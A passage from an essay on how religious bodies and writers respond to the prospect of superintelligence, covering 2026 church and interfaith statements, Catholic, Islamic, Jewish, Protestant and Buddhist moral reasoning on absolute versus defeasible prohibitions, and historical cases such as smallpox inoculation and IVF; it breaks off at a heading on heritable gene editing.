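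Some people had hoped for more. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues that Leo ignores AGI and the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it, and that parts of the encyclical resemble a 2022 paper on AI ethics. It notes that the Vatican did better in *Antiqua et Nova* and that Benanti's language was firmer.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, welcomes much of the encyclical but calls its silence about human extinction bizarre. He traces this silence to paragraph 99, where Leo says that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and do not understand what they produce. Haggstrom thinks this view easily leads to the assumption that machines could never challenge humanity's place in the world.

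The paragraph does not show that Leo took that step, which would be a mistake because superintelligence does not require understanding. He grants in the same paragraph that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computational capacity. In the previous paragraph, he says that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work, which is one of the main reasons others give for expecting to lose control of AI.

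Leo may have left superintelligence out of the encyclical because he was cautious. He warns that anything he says about AI may quickly go out of date, and popes write encyclicals for future generations. Compact similarly argues that the Vatican will not want to speak too soon about a contested concept and be contradicted by later developments. Caution explains why Leo did not predict superintelligence, but it is a weaker defence of his not mentioning it. Without predicting that it would be built, he could have said what people should do if someone tried.

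Leo's passage on alignment may be the most relevant to superintelligence. He says that making machines more moral "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He wants people to be able to debate the ethical frameworks that developers put into their systems and to hold those frameworks to shared standards of justice. He also wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". By this standard, a company that proved its superintelligence would follow the company's values perfectly would have solved a technical problem without addressing Leo's concern about justice. But people could meet the conditions of open debate and shared standards, so the passage doesn't support the view that superintelligence should never be built.

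### Brentwood and Rome

Southern Baptist leaders addressed AI again in June 2026, when the presidents of all six of their seminaries supported Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). The statement advises pastors that they may use AI for research and brainstorming if they are open about it, but must not delegate preaching, counselling or the training of new disciples to it. It does not mention superintelligence or call for a ban on any kind of AI.

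Some of this advice rests on intrinsic grounds. The drafters call making disciples "a uniquely human practice that cannot be automated". On this view, a machine could not be a minister even if it wrote flawless sermons and never gave bad advice, so no improvement in AI would change the rule. But the rule limits only what a church may do with the machine, so people could build superintelligence without breaking it.

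The drafters also write that God is in control of the development of AI and that "nothing will be created that surprises Him". This does not rule out objections, because most Christians believe that God foresaw the golden calf and still condemned it. The drafters themselves hold people responsible for how they develop and use their tools.

The following month the Vatican hosted a conference of more than 200 people at the popes' summer estate in Castel Gandolfo. The guests included 30 Nobel laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), which describes the Vatican as a "moral convenor" of scientists and statesmen. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, adds that religious leaders from several faiths and experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended. On 16 July the participants issued the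 Rome Declaration, published in full as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The Vatican only convened the participants, so the declaration is not Church teaching.

The participants do not name superintelligence, but they address recursive self-improvement, which may be the quickest route to it. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. Their declaration says that nobody should start a fully automated version "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". It also asks for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. Clarke reports that less than two weeks later more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, so the declaration's condition on full automation may soon matter in practice.

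The condition is fairly weak, because a laboratory with good monitoring and a reliable off-switch could meet it without wider scientific consensus and without asking the public. The Pro-Human AI Declaration was stricter four months earlier, opposing autonomous self-improvement without exception. The Rome Declaration also bases its case entirely on consequences: nuclear war, cyberattacks, mass unemployment, lies that destroy trust, and the concentration of power in a few countries and companies.

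The participants ask for a way to stop self-improving AI rather than for its irreversible renunciation, though they make permanent demands elsewhere in the same document. They call for the "verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons" and say that an automated system should "never" make the final decision to launch one.

The table compares the statements that ask for limits on AI or on its use.

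| Statement | Date | Ground | Duration | What would lift the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical letter to President Trump | May 2025 | Nobody knows how to control smarter-than-human machines | "Not yet", as worded | A way to control them |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Risks to life, control, freedom, dignity and livelihoods | At least "not yet", and compatible with "never" | Scientific consensus and public buy-in are both necessary, but may not be enough |
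| Benanti's article | By May 2026 | Human control and freedom, with a belief that only humans have souls | "Not yet" for building; "never" for machine masters, rights and lethal decisions | Scientific consensus and public consent, for building only |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | March 2026 | Replacement of people, loss of control, concentrated power | "Not yet" for superintelligence; no end to the rule against designing persons | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
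| *Magnifica Humanitas* | May 2026 | Human dignity, justice and the power of a few companies | No position on superintelligence; sometimes a slower pace for AI in general | Open debate and shared standards of justice would answer the worry about who sets AI's values |
| Brentwood Statement (Lifeway Christian Resources) | June 2026 | The image of God and the personal nature of ministry | No position on superintelligence; permanent limits on AI in ministry | Nothing, for the limits on ministry |
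| Rome Declaration (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly) | July 2026 | War, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated power | "Not yet" for fully automated self-improvement | The means to monitor and halt it |

### Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu leaders

Christians wrote or hosted most of these texts, but leaders of other religions have joined them in several appeals about AI. In July 2024, at a Vatican-sponsored event in Hiroshima, representatives of 11 religions signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a list of principles for developing AI. Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024) lists Buddhist and Hindu leaders among the participants. Jewish and Muslim representatives had signed earlier. The organisers chose a city that had been destroyed by an atomic bomb, but Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to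 change the narrative* reports that participants talked less about an AI apocalypse than about how AI might help build peace.

Moore also joined a group of Jewish and Christian leaders in Rome, among them the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman and Rabbi David Bashevkin. Their main demand is in the headline of Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. They write that people, being made in the image of God, have a "capacity to co-create with the Divine" and a responsibility to look after the world. Co-creation is a reason for people to invent things, so the demand for human control supports limiting superintelligence more than it supports condemning all attempts to make intelligent machines.

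*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, from a roundtable of experts and scholars of many nations and faiths, does mention superintelligence. The group notes that companies are spending vast sums on technologies that could surpass human intelligence, and says that this calls for moral leadership and urgent action. Its stated worries are inequality, concentrated power and environmental damage. It wants people to develop AI "responsibly", which assumes that development will continue.

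None of these appeals can settle what Judaism, Islam, Buddhism or Hinduism teaches about superintelligence. A pope can publish a document that binds Catholics, but no single rabbi or mufti speaks for all Jews or all Muslims, and Buddhists and Hindus have no common authority. A rabbi who signs an interfaith appeal may be following a detailed argument from Jewish law or only endorsing a sentence about dignity. Without a central authority, a tradition's official and permanent rejection of superintelligence would be hard to recognise. It would more likely emerge from many separate rulings that agreed than from one declaration.

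### Who says "never"

None of the official bodies behind these statements says people should permanently renounce superintelligence. The clearest support for that view comes from individual writers, and even they tend to address something broader.

In his review of the encyclical, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, David Engels wants the Church to be more willing to refuse. He calculates that little more than a quarter of Leo's 245 paragraphs deal with AI and related technologies, and he accuses the pope of leaving it to governments to set limits. He asks whether Christians should use AI, genetic enhancement and brain implants, and if so, how far they may go. He thinks the Church's strength lies in saying "No" when it has to, and in binding believers to that decision "regardless of whatever worldly consequences it may entail".

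These last words describe an exceptionless norm, but Engels has not settled exactly what the Church must say "No" to, and he does not say that it is superintelligence. He worries more about technologies that would change human beings themselves, such as genetic enhancement and mind uploading, because he thinks they could destroy humanity's likeness to God. He also leaves open whether Christians may use AI within limits.

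The Orthodox writer for The Cannon Online comes closer to an intrinsic objection. He believes Catholic documents teach that all efforts to supersede or replace man are "intrinsically evil". If they are, and if building superintelligence is such an effort, then nobody may ever build it. But a laboratory that only wants better medicines is not necessarily trying to supersede or replace man.

The English novelist and Orthodox Christian Paul Kingsnorth attacks AI as part of what he calls the Machine, the combination of money, power and technology that he thinks is remaking the world. Evidence that a superintelligence was safe would do little to answer this objection, because even a perfectly safe one might extend the Machine further than anything before it. The objection also applies to many things besides superintelligence, including many that most churches use every day.

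Bishops may be cautious in official statements because they reject the claim that superintelligence should never be built, doubt that it is possible, or want to wait until they know what it would be. They are not generally reluctant to forbid technologies. The Catholic Church condemns in vitro fertilisation, and the Vatican called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets in the same document that mentioned superintelligence without asking for a ban on it.

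## Whether a wrong in itself is a wrong for ever

Churches that stop short of saying "never" to superintelligence may just be cautious. But a person can also believe that building superintelligence is wrong in itself without being committed to "never". The full argument for "never" would run like this:

1. Building any superintelligence is an act of a certain kind, such as making a mind.
2. Acts of that kind are wrong in themselves.
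3. Nothing could ever justify an act of that kind.
4. Therefore nobody may ever build a superintelligence.

The intrinsic objection is only the second step. A critic also needs the first step, that the forbidden kind takes in every superintelligence, and the third, that the norm is exceptionless. (Treating extinction as an infinite loss is another way to reach "never", but it starts from consequences.)

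### If the rule has exceptions

A critic who accepts the first two steps but rejects the third regards building superintelligence as a defeasible wrong, like a lie told to save a life. Building it would require a very good reason, such as an epidemic that nothing else could stop. Even then, people would have reason to regret building it, and perhaps a duty to switch it off once the epidemic was over. This position is closer to "never, unless" than to "not yet", because someone who says "not yet" has no objection once developers meet the conditions and would be happy to leave the machine on.

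Evidence of safety could change this critic's decision about making a mind without changing how wrong she thinks it is. Suppose she thinks it is about as wrong as breaking a solemn promise. She might accept it for the sake of a malaria vaccine if the machine was safe, but refuse if there was a one in ten chance that it would kill us.

### If the description leaves some machines out

Superintelligence is defined only by what a system can do. The religious arguments are about other things, such as whether it has a mind, whether it is a person, why people built it and whether they obey it. So a critic has to show that anything able to outperform us at most cognitive tasks must also have the feature they object to.

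An intrinsic objection to superintelligence is not permanent just because today's systems have the feature it is based on. Suppose every system trained by present methods turned out to be a person. Anyone who objects to making persons for use would have to oppose every current project. But if engineers then found a way to build equally capable tools that were not persons, the objection would not apply to those tools. It would only rule out building superintelligence by present methods.

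A critic can avoid this problem by objecting to the making of anything that surpasses human beings, since this covers every superintelligence by definition. But it is hard to show that surpassing us in ability is wrong. By contrast, nearly everyone would agree that nothing could justify making a person in order to enslave them, but many superintelligences might not be persons. An argument for "never" has to identify a wrong that is involved in making any superintelligence and is serious enough to allow no exceptions, and it is hard to find one that meets both conditions. Rules about killing show the same difficulty, since most people think "never kill" has exceptions, and the rule that has none, "never murder", covers far fewer acts.

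### Catholic teaching on the object of the act

Catholic moral theologians ask what a person is choosing to do, why, and in what circumstances. They call what the person is choosing to do the object of the act. In his encyclical *Veritatis splendor*, John Paul II (1993) teaches that the morality of an act depends primarily on its object. He quotes the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas on a man who robs to feed the poor. The man's intention is good, but the object of his act is still robbery.

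Consequences are among an act's circumstances. They can make a bad act less serious, but they cannot make it good. So an act that is evil because of its object is evil "always and per se", and the norm against it binds "without any exception". As examples, John Paul II repeats a list from the Second Vatican Council that includes genocide, torture, slavery, and working conditions that treat people as "mere instruments of profit".

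The list also includes mutilation, yet Catholic hospitals amputate gangrenous legs. Catholics do not regard this as an exception, because the object of the surgeon's act is treating a patient, not maiming someone, even if the two acts would look much the same on film. John Paul II insists that the object of an act is not merely a physical process, and that we can identify it only from the perspective of the person acting.

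This makes it harder to show that building superintelligence is always wrong. Engineers running the same physical process, a training program on thousands of computers, might be choosing to make a tool for discovering drugs, a servant with a mind of its own, or a ruler. Making the servant is the clearest candidate for an absolute prohibition, because slavery is already on the list of acts that are always wrong. A Catholic could condemn that project absolutely and have no intrinsic objection to the tool.

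Some Catholic theologians have objected that exceptionless norms are too easy to produce. "Never murder" has no exceptions because "murder" already means wrongful killing. The objection has some force, but "torturing a prisoner to get information" doesn't include wrongness in its meaning, and many people still think nothing could justify it. "Usurping God's place" is more like "murder" because it already implies that the act is wrong, so critics of superintelligence should look for a description that states plainly what the builder does and lets others see that it is wrong.

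John Paul II also doubts that anyone can calculate all the good and bad effects of an act, and he asks how such debatable calculations could justify an absolute obligation. He is arguing against theologians who use these calculations to excuse what the Church forbids, but his point applies equally to anyone who uses a forecast of disaster to prove that we may never build something.

A Catholic who finds no absolute moral rule against superintelligence can still oppose building it now. Crisis Magazine's *Locating Right and Wrong* gives the example of sex within marriage, which is good in kind but not permissible at every time and place. Building a superintelligent research tool might likewise be wrong while nobody knows how to control it, and right once someone does.

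### Islamic law and blocked means

Islamic jurists draw a distinction that at first resembles Comstock's. Kamali explains in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence* that Islamic law forbids some acts for their own sake (*haram li-dhatih*), such as murder, theft and adultery, and others because of something else (*haram li-ghayrih*). Praying in stolen clothes is of the second kind, because prayer is good in itself and is forbidden here only because the clothes are stolen.

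A Muslim may do what is forbidden for its own sake only in dire necessity, when there is a threat to life, religion, intellect, lineage or property. He may drink wine, for example, if it will save his life. Ordinary hardship is enough to permit what is forbidden only because of what it may lead to, so a doctor may examine a patient's private parts even when the illness is not dangerous.

So an act can be forbidden for its own sake and still have exceptions. *Necessity in Islamic Law* (Al-Mutairi, 1997) discusses a believer who renounces his faith aloud under threat of death. Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, hold that he may say the words if he keeps his faith in his heart. He does not sin, but the prohibition remains, and he is free to refuse and die. This is very close to a defeasible wrong. Some prohibitions are stricter, since jurists generally agree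 that a man may not kill an innocent person to save himself.

Al-Mutairi sets conditions on any plea of necessity. The necessity must be genuine, the remedy must not cause an equal or greater injury, and the permission goes no further than the necessity. A laboratory that wanted to build superintelligence before a reckless rival could perhaps meet the first condition, but it would struggle with the last. A starving man who eats carrion can stop when he reaches a town, but people might be unable to switch off a superintelligence when the danger had passed.

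Many Muslim objections to building superintelligence would belong to the second kind. Islamic law forbids worshipping a machine for its own sake, but building the machine is at most a means to worshipping it. Jurists sometimes forbid a lawful act because of where it leads, which they call blocking the means. Al-Mutairi describes four grades of means, according to how likely the harm is:

- The harm is practically certain, as when someone digs a pit in front of a public doorway.
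- The harm is very likely, as when someone sells weapons during a civil war.
- The harm is frequent but not very likely, as with certain sales on credit that people use to disguise interest.
- The harm is rare, as when someone grows grapes that another person might turn into wine.

All the jurists forbid the pit and allow the grapes. The Maliki and Hanbali schools also forbid the two grades in between, but the Hanafi and Shafi'i schools do not. According to SeekersGuidance's *Does the Shafi’i school use Sadd al-Dharia’ as a source of law?*, al-Shafi'i dismissed the fear that a permitted act would lead to a forbidden one as conjecture. A Maliki and a Shafi'i could therefore agree that superintelligence would very probably lead to disaster but disagree about whether this principle forbids building it. The Shafi'i might still forbid it by appealing to the hadith against harming others.

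Evidence can move an act from one grade to another. If research made catastrophe as unlikely as any particular bunch of grapes being made into wine, no school would block superintelligence on this ground. One laboratory's good record might not be enough, because the jurists, as Al-Mutairi explains, look at where an act can be expected to lead, whatever the person intends and whatever actually happens. For example, they forbid an unmarried man and woman to be alone together even if no sin follows.

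A ruler can also block a means temporarily. The caliph Umar asked Hudhayfah, a companion of the Prophet, to divorce his new Jewish wife. When Hudhayfah asked whether the marriage was unlawful, Umar replied that it was lawful, but he feared other men would follow the example and leave Muslim women unmarried. According to Al-Mutairi, Umar thought the interest of society required the restriction at that time. If so, there was no reason to keep the restriction once that fear had passed.

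Kamali writes that where Islamic law gives no ruling, jurists presume that people may act as they like, because the Qur'an says that God created everything on earth for their benefit. No verse mentions superintelligence, so a Muslim who objects to it as wrong in itself has to prove that it is forbidden.

### Torah and fence

Jewish law distinguishes the prohibitions in the Torah from those that rabbis added, many of them as a "fence" to keep people from breaking the Torah's own. The Torah forbids cooking a kid in its mother's milk. The rabbis also forbade eating chicken with milk, even though chickens don't produce milk, in case people went on to eat other meat with it. When it is unclear whether a rule applies, Jews should generally be strict if the rule comes from the Torah and may be lenient if it comes from the rabbis.

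In Jewish law, the duty to save life overrides almost every other commandment. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic debate, makes three exceptions: a Jew should die rather than commit murder, idolatry, or certain sexual sins such as incest and adultery. These are the closest thing in Jewish law to exceptionless norms. A rabbi who wanted to forbid superintelligence without exception would probably have to bring it under one of them, and idolatry looks the most promising. But making something that other people might worship is not clearly idolatry, as the story of Moses and the bronze serpent suggests. If the rabbi forbade it on most other grounds, he would have to allow an exception for somebody who really needed a superintelligence to save lives.

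Evidence of safety does not always overturn a rule that the rabbis made because of a danger. They forbade drinking water that had stood uncovered, because a snake might have drunk from it and left its venom. Medieval rabbis in northern Europe, where there were few such snakes, allowed people to drink it. But under Jewish law, something a court has forbidden by vote can be permitted only by another vote, even if the original reason has gone. The medieval rabbis avoided this requirement by arguing that the ban had only ever applied to places with snakes.

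A rule made in response to a danger can remain binding after the danger has passed, if the people who made the rule gave it its own authority. Rabbis who decided to forbid superintelligence because nobody could control it would do well to state at the outset whether the ban would also cover a superintelligence that people could control.

### Divine commands and Christian prudence

Protestants have usually held that only God's word can bind the conscience, so they separate what scripture commands from what prudence recommends. Some of the first Christians in Corinth would not eat meat from pagan sacrifices. Paul tells the Corinthians to flee from idolatry, without qualification. But he thinks the meat itself is harmless, and that whether to eat it depends on who else is at the table. He would rather give up meat altogether than lead a weaker believer into sin.

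A Protestant who holds that building superintelligence is always wrong has to derive that view from scripture. The Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of faith that many Presbyterians still use, accepts whatever follows from the Bible "by good and necessary consequence". The rule that only God may create minds probably does not meet this standard, because the Bible nowhere plainly teaches it. Warnings against pride and recklessness are much easier to find, but Christians still have to judge each project for themselves.

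A divine command can also be temporary even if it allows no exceptions. Leviticus bans pork without exception, but most Christians believe that God has since lifted the ban. This possibility matters little for superintelligence, since few Protestants expect a new revelation on the subject.

### Intention and suffering in Buddhist ethics

Buddhists do not believe in a creator whose place an engineer could usurp. In an early discourse, the Buddha identifies karma with intention. Buddhists undertake the precepts as training rules, the first of which is to refrain from killing living beings. Theravada commentators say that a person fully breaks this precept only if there is a living being, the person knows it is alive, intends to kill it and acts on that intention, and the being dies.

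A Buddhist who judged superintelligence in this way would ask whether its builders acted from greed or compassion, and how much suffering would follow. The answers could differ from one machine to the next, so they seem unlikely to support a permanent objection to all of them. Machines that could suffer might be an exception, because the Buddha told his lay followers not to trade in living beings, and a company that sold conscious machines would arguably be doing that.

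Buddhists disagree about exceptions. A Mahayana text tells of a ship's captain, the Buddha in a former life, who killed a robber to stop him from murdering five hundred passengers, and was willing to go to hell for it. Theravada teachers have generally been much less willing to accept that anyone can kill out of compassion. A Mahayana Buddhist might use the story to defend somebody who built superintelligence to prevent greater suffering. But the captain expected to suffer for the act himself, whereas a developer's mistake would harm everybody.

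### How the ban on usury narrowed

Catholics once condemned almost any charge for lending money, but most now have savings accounts that earn interest. Some theologians nevertheless deny that the norm against usury has changed.

In *On Usury*, Aquinas calls it "unjust in itself" to take payment for a loan of money. He compares it to selling someone wine and then charging him again for drinking it. We use up wine by drinking it and money by spending it, so there is no separate use to sell, and the lender may ask only for what he lent.

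Nearly five centuries later, in 1745, Benedict XIV ruled out the usual excuses in *Vix pervenit*. Profit on a loan is still usury even if the gain is small, the borrower is rich, or he invests the money and prospers. This is about as clear as an exceptionless norm can be. But Benedict also allowed that a lender could sometimes charge for reasons "not at all intrinsic to the contract", and he criticised both those who thought all profit from money was usurious and those who thought none of it was.

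In *A Thomistic Approach to Usury*, Advent explains when a lender may charge for a loan without committing usury. Suppose I have set money aside to register for an event at a discount. If I lend it to you and have to pay the full price later, I may ask you for the difference, because the loan cost me that much. A merchant who takes money out of his business to lend it may also charge for the profit he gives up. For several hundred years, theologians often wanted proof that the lender had lost something. Around 1900, Cardinal Jozef-Ernest van Roey argued that a modern economy offers so many opportunities for profit that lenders always give something up. If he was right, a lender who charges no more than he has given up is not a usurer.

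Advent takes no position on what the Church itself now teaches. But a longer Advent article finds that these later writers all accept Aquinas's argument and disagree only about which charges count as usury.

A sceptic will suspect that they abandoned the rule against usury while still using the word. Benedict XIV had warned that some people would "falsely and rashly persuade themselves" that a lawful reason for charging interest is always available, and van Roey came close to saying that it is. Van Roey's defence is that the economy had changed, so a claim that was false in 1745 had become true. On his account, the rule still condemns as a usurer any lender who charges a desperate borrower far more than the money could have earned elsewhere.

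Theologians changed their minds about what a lender gives up, and therefore about which charges were usury. They did not discover that usury was harmless. If a church adopted an exceptionless norm against making persons for use, evidence about which machines are persons could similarly narrow what the norm forbids. A perfect safety record would not narrow it, just as a borrower's wealth did not make usury permissible.

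Religious authorities can also widen a prohibition. Islamic law forbids interest, and Al-Mutairi describes a way around it. One man sells goods to another for twenty pounds, payable in three months, and immediately buys them back for fifteen in cash. The second man now has fifteen pounds and owes twenty. The Malikis and Hanbalis treat this as a loan at interest and forbid it. A church that had forbidden machine rulers might similarly go on to forbid machine advisers if it found that nobody dared to refuse their advice.

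### The objections compared

The table lists the main objections and the premise each depends on. "Shared control" means the public can contest what the system does and shut it down.

| Objection | Premise it depends on | Would proof of safety answer it? | Would shared control answer it? | "Never" or "not yet"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing God | Only God may create minds, and a superintelligence would have one | No | No | "Never", if the norm has no exceptions; no objection to a machine without a mind |
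| Tower of Babel | The builders act from pride | No | No | "Not yet": until the builders' motives change |
| Idolatry | People would worship it | Partly, since people could destroy an idol that they controlled | No | "Not yet": until there is evidence that people would not worship it |
| Replacing human beings | It would take over the role that God gave people | No | Largely, if people went on deciding for themselves | "Never" for a replacement; no objection to an adviser |
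| A person made for use | It would be a person, and its makers would make it serve | No, and it might strengthen the objection | No, since the person would only have more masters | "Never" for such a person; no objection to a tool |
| Catastrophe | The risk is too great for the benefit | Yes | Not by itself | "Not yet" |
| Infinite loss | Extinction is infinitely bad, and only building risks it | No, because no test brings the risk to zero | No | "Never", if both parts of the premise are true |
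| Endangering people without their consent | The risk is grave, and people have not agreed to it | Yes | Only if the public also agreed to the risk beforehand | "Not yet" |
| Domination by the owners | A few people would control it | No | Yes | "Not yet" |
| Domination by the machine | Nobody could remove it | Only proof that people could remove it, not proof that it was kind | Yes | "Never" for a machine that nobody can remove |
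| No master but God | People would give it unlimited authority | No | Only if people did not treat its word as final | "Never" for a machine with unlimited authority |

Many critics hold several of these objections at once, so a developer who answers one of them may not change anybody's mind.

A developer could answer the objection to making persons for use by building a superintelligent person that is free, but anyone who fears catastrophe or a machine ruler would object to a free superintelligence. Together, these objections rule out every superintelligence that is a person, at least until somebody finds good reason to trust one that nobody controls. They do not rule out tools, and although people may still worry about accidents with a tool or about who owns it, those worries support only a delay rather than a permanent ban.

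Playing God is the only intrinsic objection that could forbid every superintelligence, and it could do so only if anything that capable must have a mind. A critic who wants to forbid them all permanently should probably put most effort into arguing that a mind is necessary.

### Moral norms and the law of the land

A person can believe that building superintelligence is always wrong and still not want a permanent law against it. In *The Force of Human Law*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that the law should not suppress every vice. Laws are made for whole populations, and most people are far from perfect. So the law should forbid only the more serious wrongs, which most people can avoid, and especially those that harm others and would make society impossible if allowed, such as murder and theft. If the law demands more than people can bear, they may commit worse wrongs.

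Aquinas thought that an act could be unjust in itself and that the state could still reasonably allow it. Usury was one of his examples. He writes that human law had permitted it so as not to deprive many people of its advantages, not because it was just.

His argument protects superintelligence less than it protected moneylenders. Only a few companies could try to build superintelligence, so a ban would not be too hard for ordinary people to obey. Whether the act harms others depends on the objection. A machine that killed or ruled people would plainly harm others, but the builders' pride might harm nobody else, and it would be hard to prove in court.

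A believer who thinks that only God may create minds could therefore campaign for a ban on superintelligence solely because it is dangerous, and agree that parliament should lift the ban if the danger passed. She would still refuse to work in a laboratory building it. Comstock opposed purely sectarian bans and would approve of her position.

Aquinas would not have shared Comstock's reason. He thought rulers were permitted to put heretics to death, so he did not limit the law out of respect for people who disagreed about religion. Someone who followed him fully could consistently ask the state to ban superintelligence as an offence against God, provided the offence was grave enough and people could bear the ban. An argument against such a law in a country with many faiths has to come from outside Aquinas's thought.

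Permitting something is different from approving of it. *Law is grounded in reason* defends human laws that leave some sins unpunished, but adds that a human law approving what divine law condemns would be very different. A government that merely left superintelligence legal would be permitting it. Paying for it out of taxes, or making every school use it, would be much closer to approval. Aquinas teaches that people may never obey a law that leads them into idolatry, so a believer who could live with a government that permitted superintelligence might have to disobey one that told her to treat the machine as the final judge of right and wrong.

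A legal ban is never permanent in the way a moral norm can be. Aquinas notes that a ruler may change the law, or exempt people from it for a time, when that is expedient. Even if a parliament banned superintelligence for ever, the next one could repeal the ban. A government might also refuse to allow exceptions to its ban because companies would abuse them, even if nobody in it believed that building superintelligence was wrong in every case.

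## How religious objections to earlier technologies met safety evidence

People who object to a technology do not always behave as their arguments imply. Past disputes over smallpox inoculation, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), heritable gene editing and nuclear deterrence give some idea of how religious communities respond to safety evidence.

### Smallpox inoculation

In July 1722 Edmund Massey preached *A sermon against the dangerous and sinful practice of inoculation*, urging a London congregation to reject a new way of preventing smallpox. An inoculator took pus from a smallpox patient and put it into small cuts in a healthy person's skin. The recipient usually had a mild case and was then protected for life.

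Massey preached on the verse in which Satan covers Job with boils, and suggested that Satan might have used something like inoculation. He argued that God sends diseases to test people's faith or punish their sins, and that nobody else has the authority to inflict them. If he was right, inoculation is wrong even when every patient recovers. The claim that only God may create minds has the same form.

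He also called the practice dangerous, and other preachers combined the two charges. According to *Variola, or Small-Pox*, an old medical account, they compared inoculation to suicide in adults and to murder in children. That comparison assumes inoculation can kill, so its strength depends on how many patients die.

Some of the first good figures on inoculation came from Boston. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister there, had learned about the procedure from a scientific journal and from Onesimus, a West African man he enslaved, who had been inoculated himself. When smallpox broke out in 1721, Mather encouraged the town's physicians to try it. Only Zabdiel Boylston was willing (Historic Bostons, *ANTI-VAXXERs and the smallpox debate of 1721*). The authorities ordered him to stop, but he carried on.

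The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reports that 844 of the 5,759 Bostonians who caught smallpox naturally died (14.7%), compared with 6 of 282 inoculated patients (2.1%). It also gives English figures that James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society, collected from correspondents, in which 12.9% of people with natural smallpox died, compared with 2.1% of inoculated patients.

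Opponents complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, so their patients were more likely to survive anyway. The comparison also favors inoculation because someone who refused it might never catch smallpox. Roughly half of Boston escaped the disease that year, so a Bostonian picked at random had about an 8% chance of dying of it. That was still nearly four times the risk of dying from inoculation, and the chance was higher for anyone not already immune from an earlier epidemic.

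Another worry was that inoculated patients, who had real smallpox, could give it to others. A group of Boston doctors warned that the practice would prolong the epidemic. The low death rate among the patients did not include deaths among people who caught the disease from them.

William Douglass, a physician and one of the fiercest critics of inoculation, claimed that it was against God's will because only God could decide who caught a disease. Christian History Institute's *Remedies from danger* reports that he also thought it unproven. When smallpox returned in 1730, Douglass offered inoculation to his own patients. Boylston's figures gave him no reason to stop believing that the choice belonged to God, so lack of proof may have been his real objection all along. If so, anyone who predicted his actions from his theology would have been wrong.

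A Boston edition of Massey's sermon came out that same year, so the theological objection evidently still had readers. But in 1752 Isaac Maddox, the bishop of Worcester, preached on behalf of a hospital that inoculated people, in the church where Massey had spoken thirty years before. Maddox's *A sermon preached before His Grace Charles Duke of Marlborough* had reached a seventh edition by about 1754, and in 1755 another clergyman, William Warburton, preached in support of the same hospital in the same church.

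In *Mr. Ring, on Vaccination*, Ring reports Maddox as saying that time and experience had removed several early objections. His example is the medical objection that smallpox was more likely to return after inoculation. Experience could refute that, but counting deaths could not show that God permits people to cause disease. Anglicans seem to have dropped the belief that God forbids it, or stopped caring about it, without anyone having disproved it. The Church of England had never officially taught that belief, so its bishops had nothing to retract.

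Some opponents asked only for delay. The physician William Wagstaffe advised his colleagues not to inoculate until experience had shown that it worked. Arbuthnot, in *Mr. Maitland's account of inoculating the small pox*, pointed out that Wagstaffe was also trying to dissuade everybody else from inoculating, so nobody would be able to gain that experience. He compared this to telling a young doctor not to practise until he had practised. Comstock makes much the same argument against a moratorium on genetically modified crops.

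### In vitro fertilisation

The Catholic Church's main objection to IVF does not depend on clinical results. When the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith issued *Donum Vitae* in 1987, Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was a healthy eight-year-old. The congregation still objected, because it opposed making a child the product of a technique. *Donum Vitae* says that "what is technically possible is not for that very reason morally admissible", a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican Condemns Human Artificial Reproduction*.

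IVF has since produced more than ten million children, most of them healthy, but the Church has not changed its position. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) reaffirms the 1987 teaching as "completely valid" and extends it to a newer method, in which a technician injects a single sperm into an egg. The congregation accepts that this method works against male infertility but calls it "intrinsically illicit".

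The congregation says that it does not reject techniques for being artificial. It allows hormone treatment, surgery for endometriosis and the unblocking of fallopian tubes, because afterwards the couple can conceive through intercourse. It rejects IVF because IVF replaces intercourse. Knowing this, a doctor in 1987 could have predicted fairly well which later treatments the Church would accept, even without knowing how safe they would be.

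The congregation also has a consequence-based objection to IVF, that it destroys embryos. Some people had blamed these losses on immature techniques and expected them to fall. The congregation considered the evidence and replied in 2008 that experience had proved them wrong, because clinics still discarded defective embryos and transferred several at once in the expectation of losing some.

Clinics can meet much of the objection about embryos by freezing unfertilised eggs and fertilising only the ones they mean to transfer, which avoids a stock of frozen embryos. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith considered this and still called freezing eggs for use in artificial procreation "morally unacceptable". We would expect that verdict if the other objection was enough by itself.

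Jewish and Sunni authorities had the same medical evidence and mostly reached a different conclusion. In 1980 Al-Azhar, the centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, issued a fatwa that permitted IVF for married couples using their own sperm and eggs. It forbade donor sperm and eggs on the grounds that using them resembles adultery and confuses the child's lineage. Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem rabbi who specialised in medical questions, opposed IVF, but most other Orthodox Jewish authorities came to allow it within marriage. They wanted to help couples fulfil the commandment to be fruitful and multiply, and many give an embryo outside the womb a much lower status than Catholics do.

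Many rabbis who permit IVF worry that a laboratory will mix up its samples, and some require a religious supervisor to watch the work. Clinics can meet this safety condition. Supervision would not resolve the Catholic objection, because the Church condemns laboratory fertilization itself, even when the right sperm and egg are used.

### Heritable gene editing

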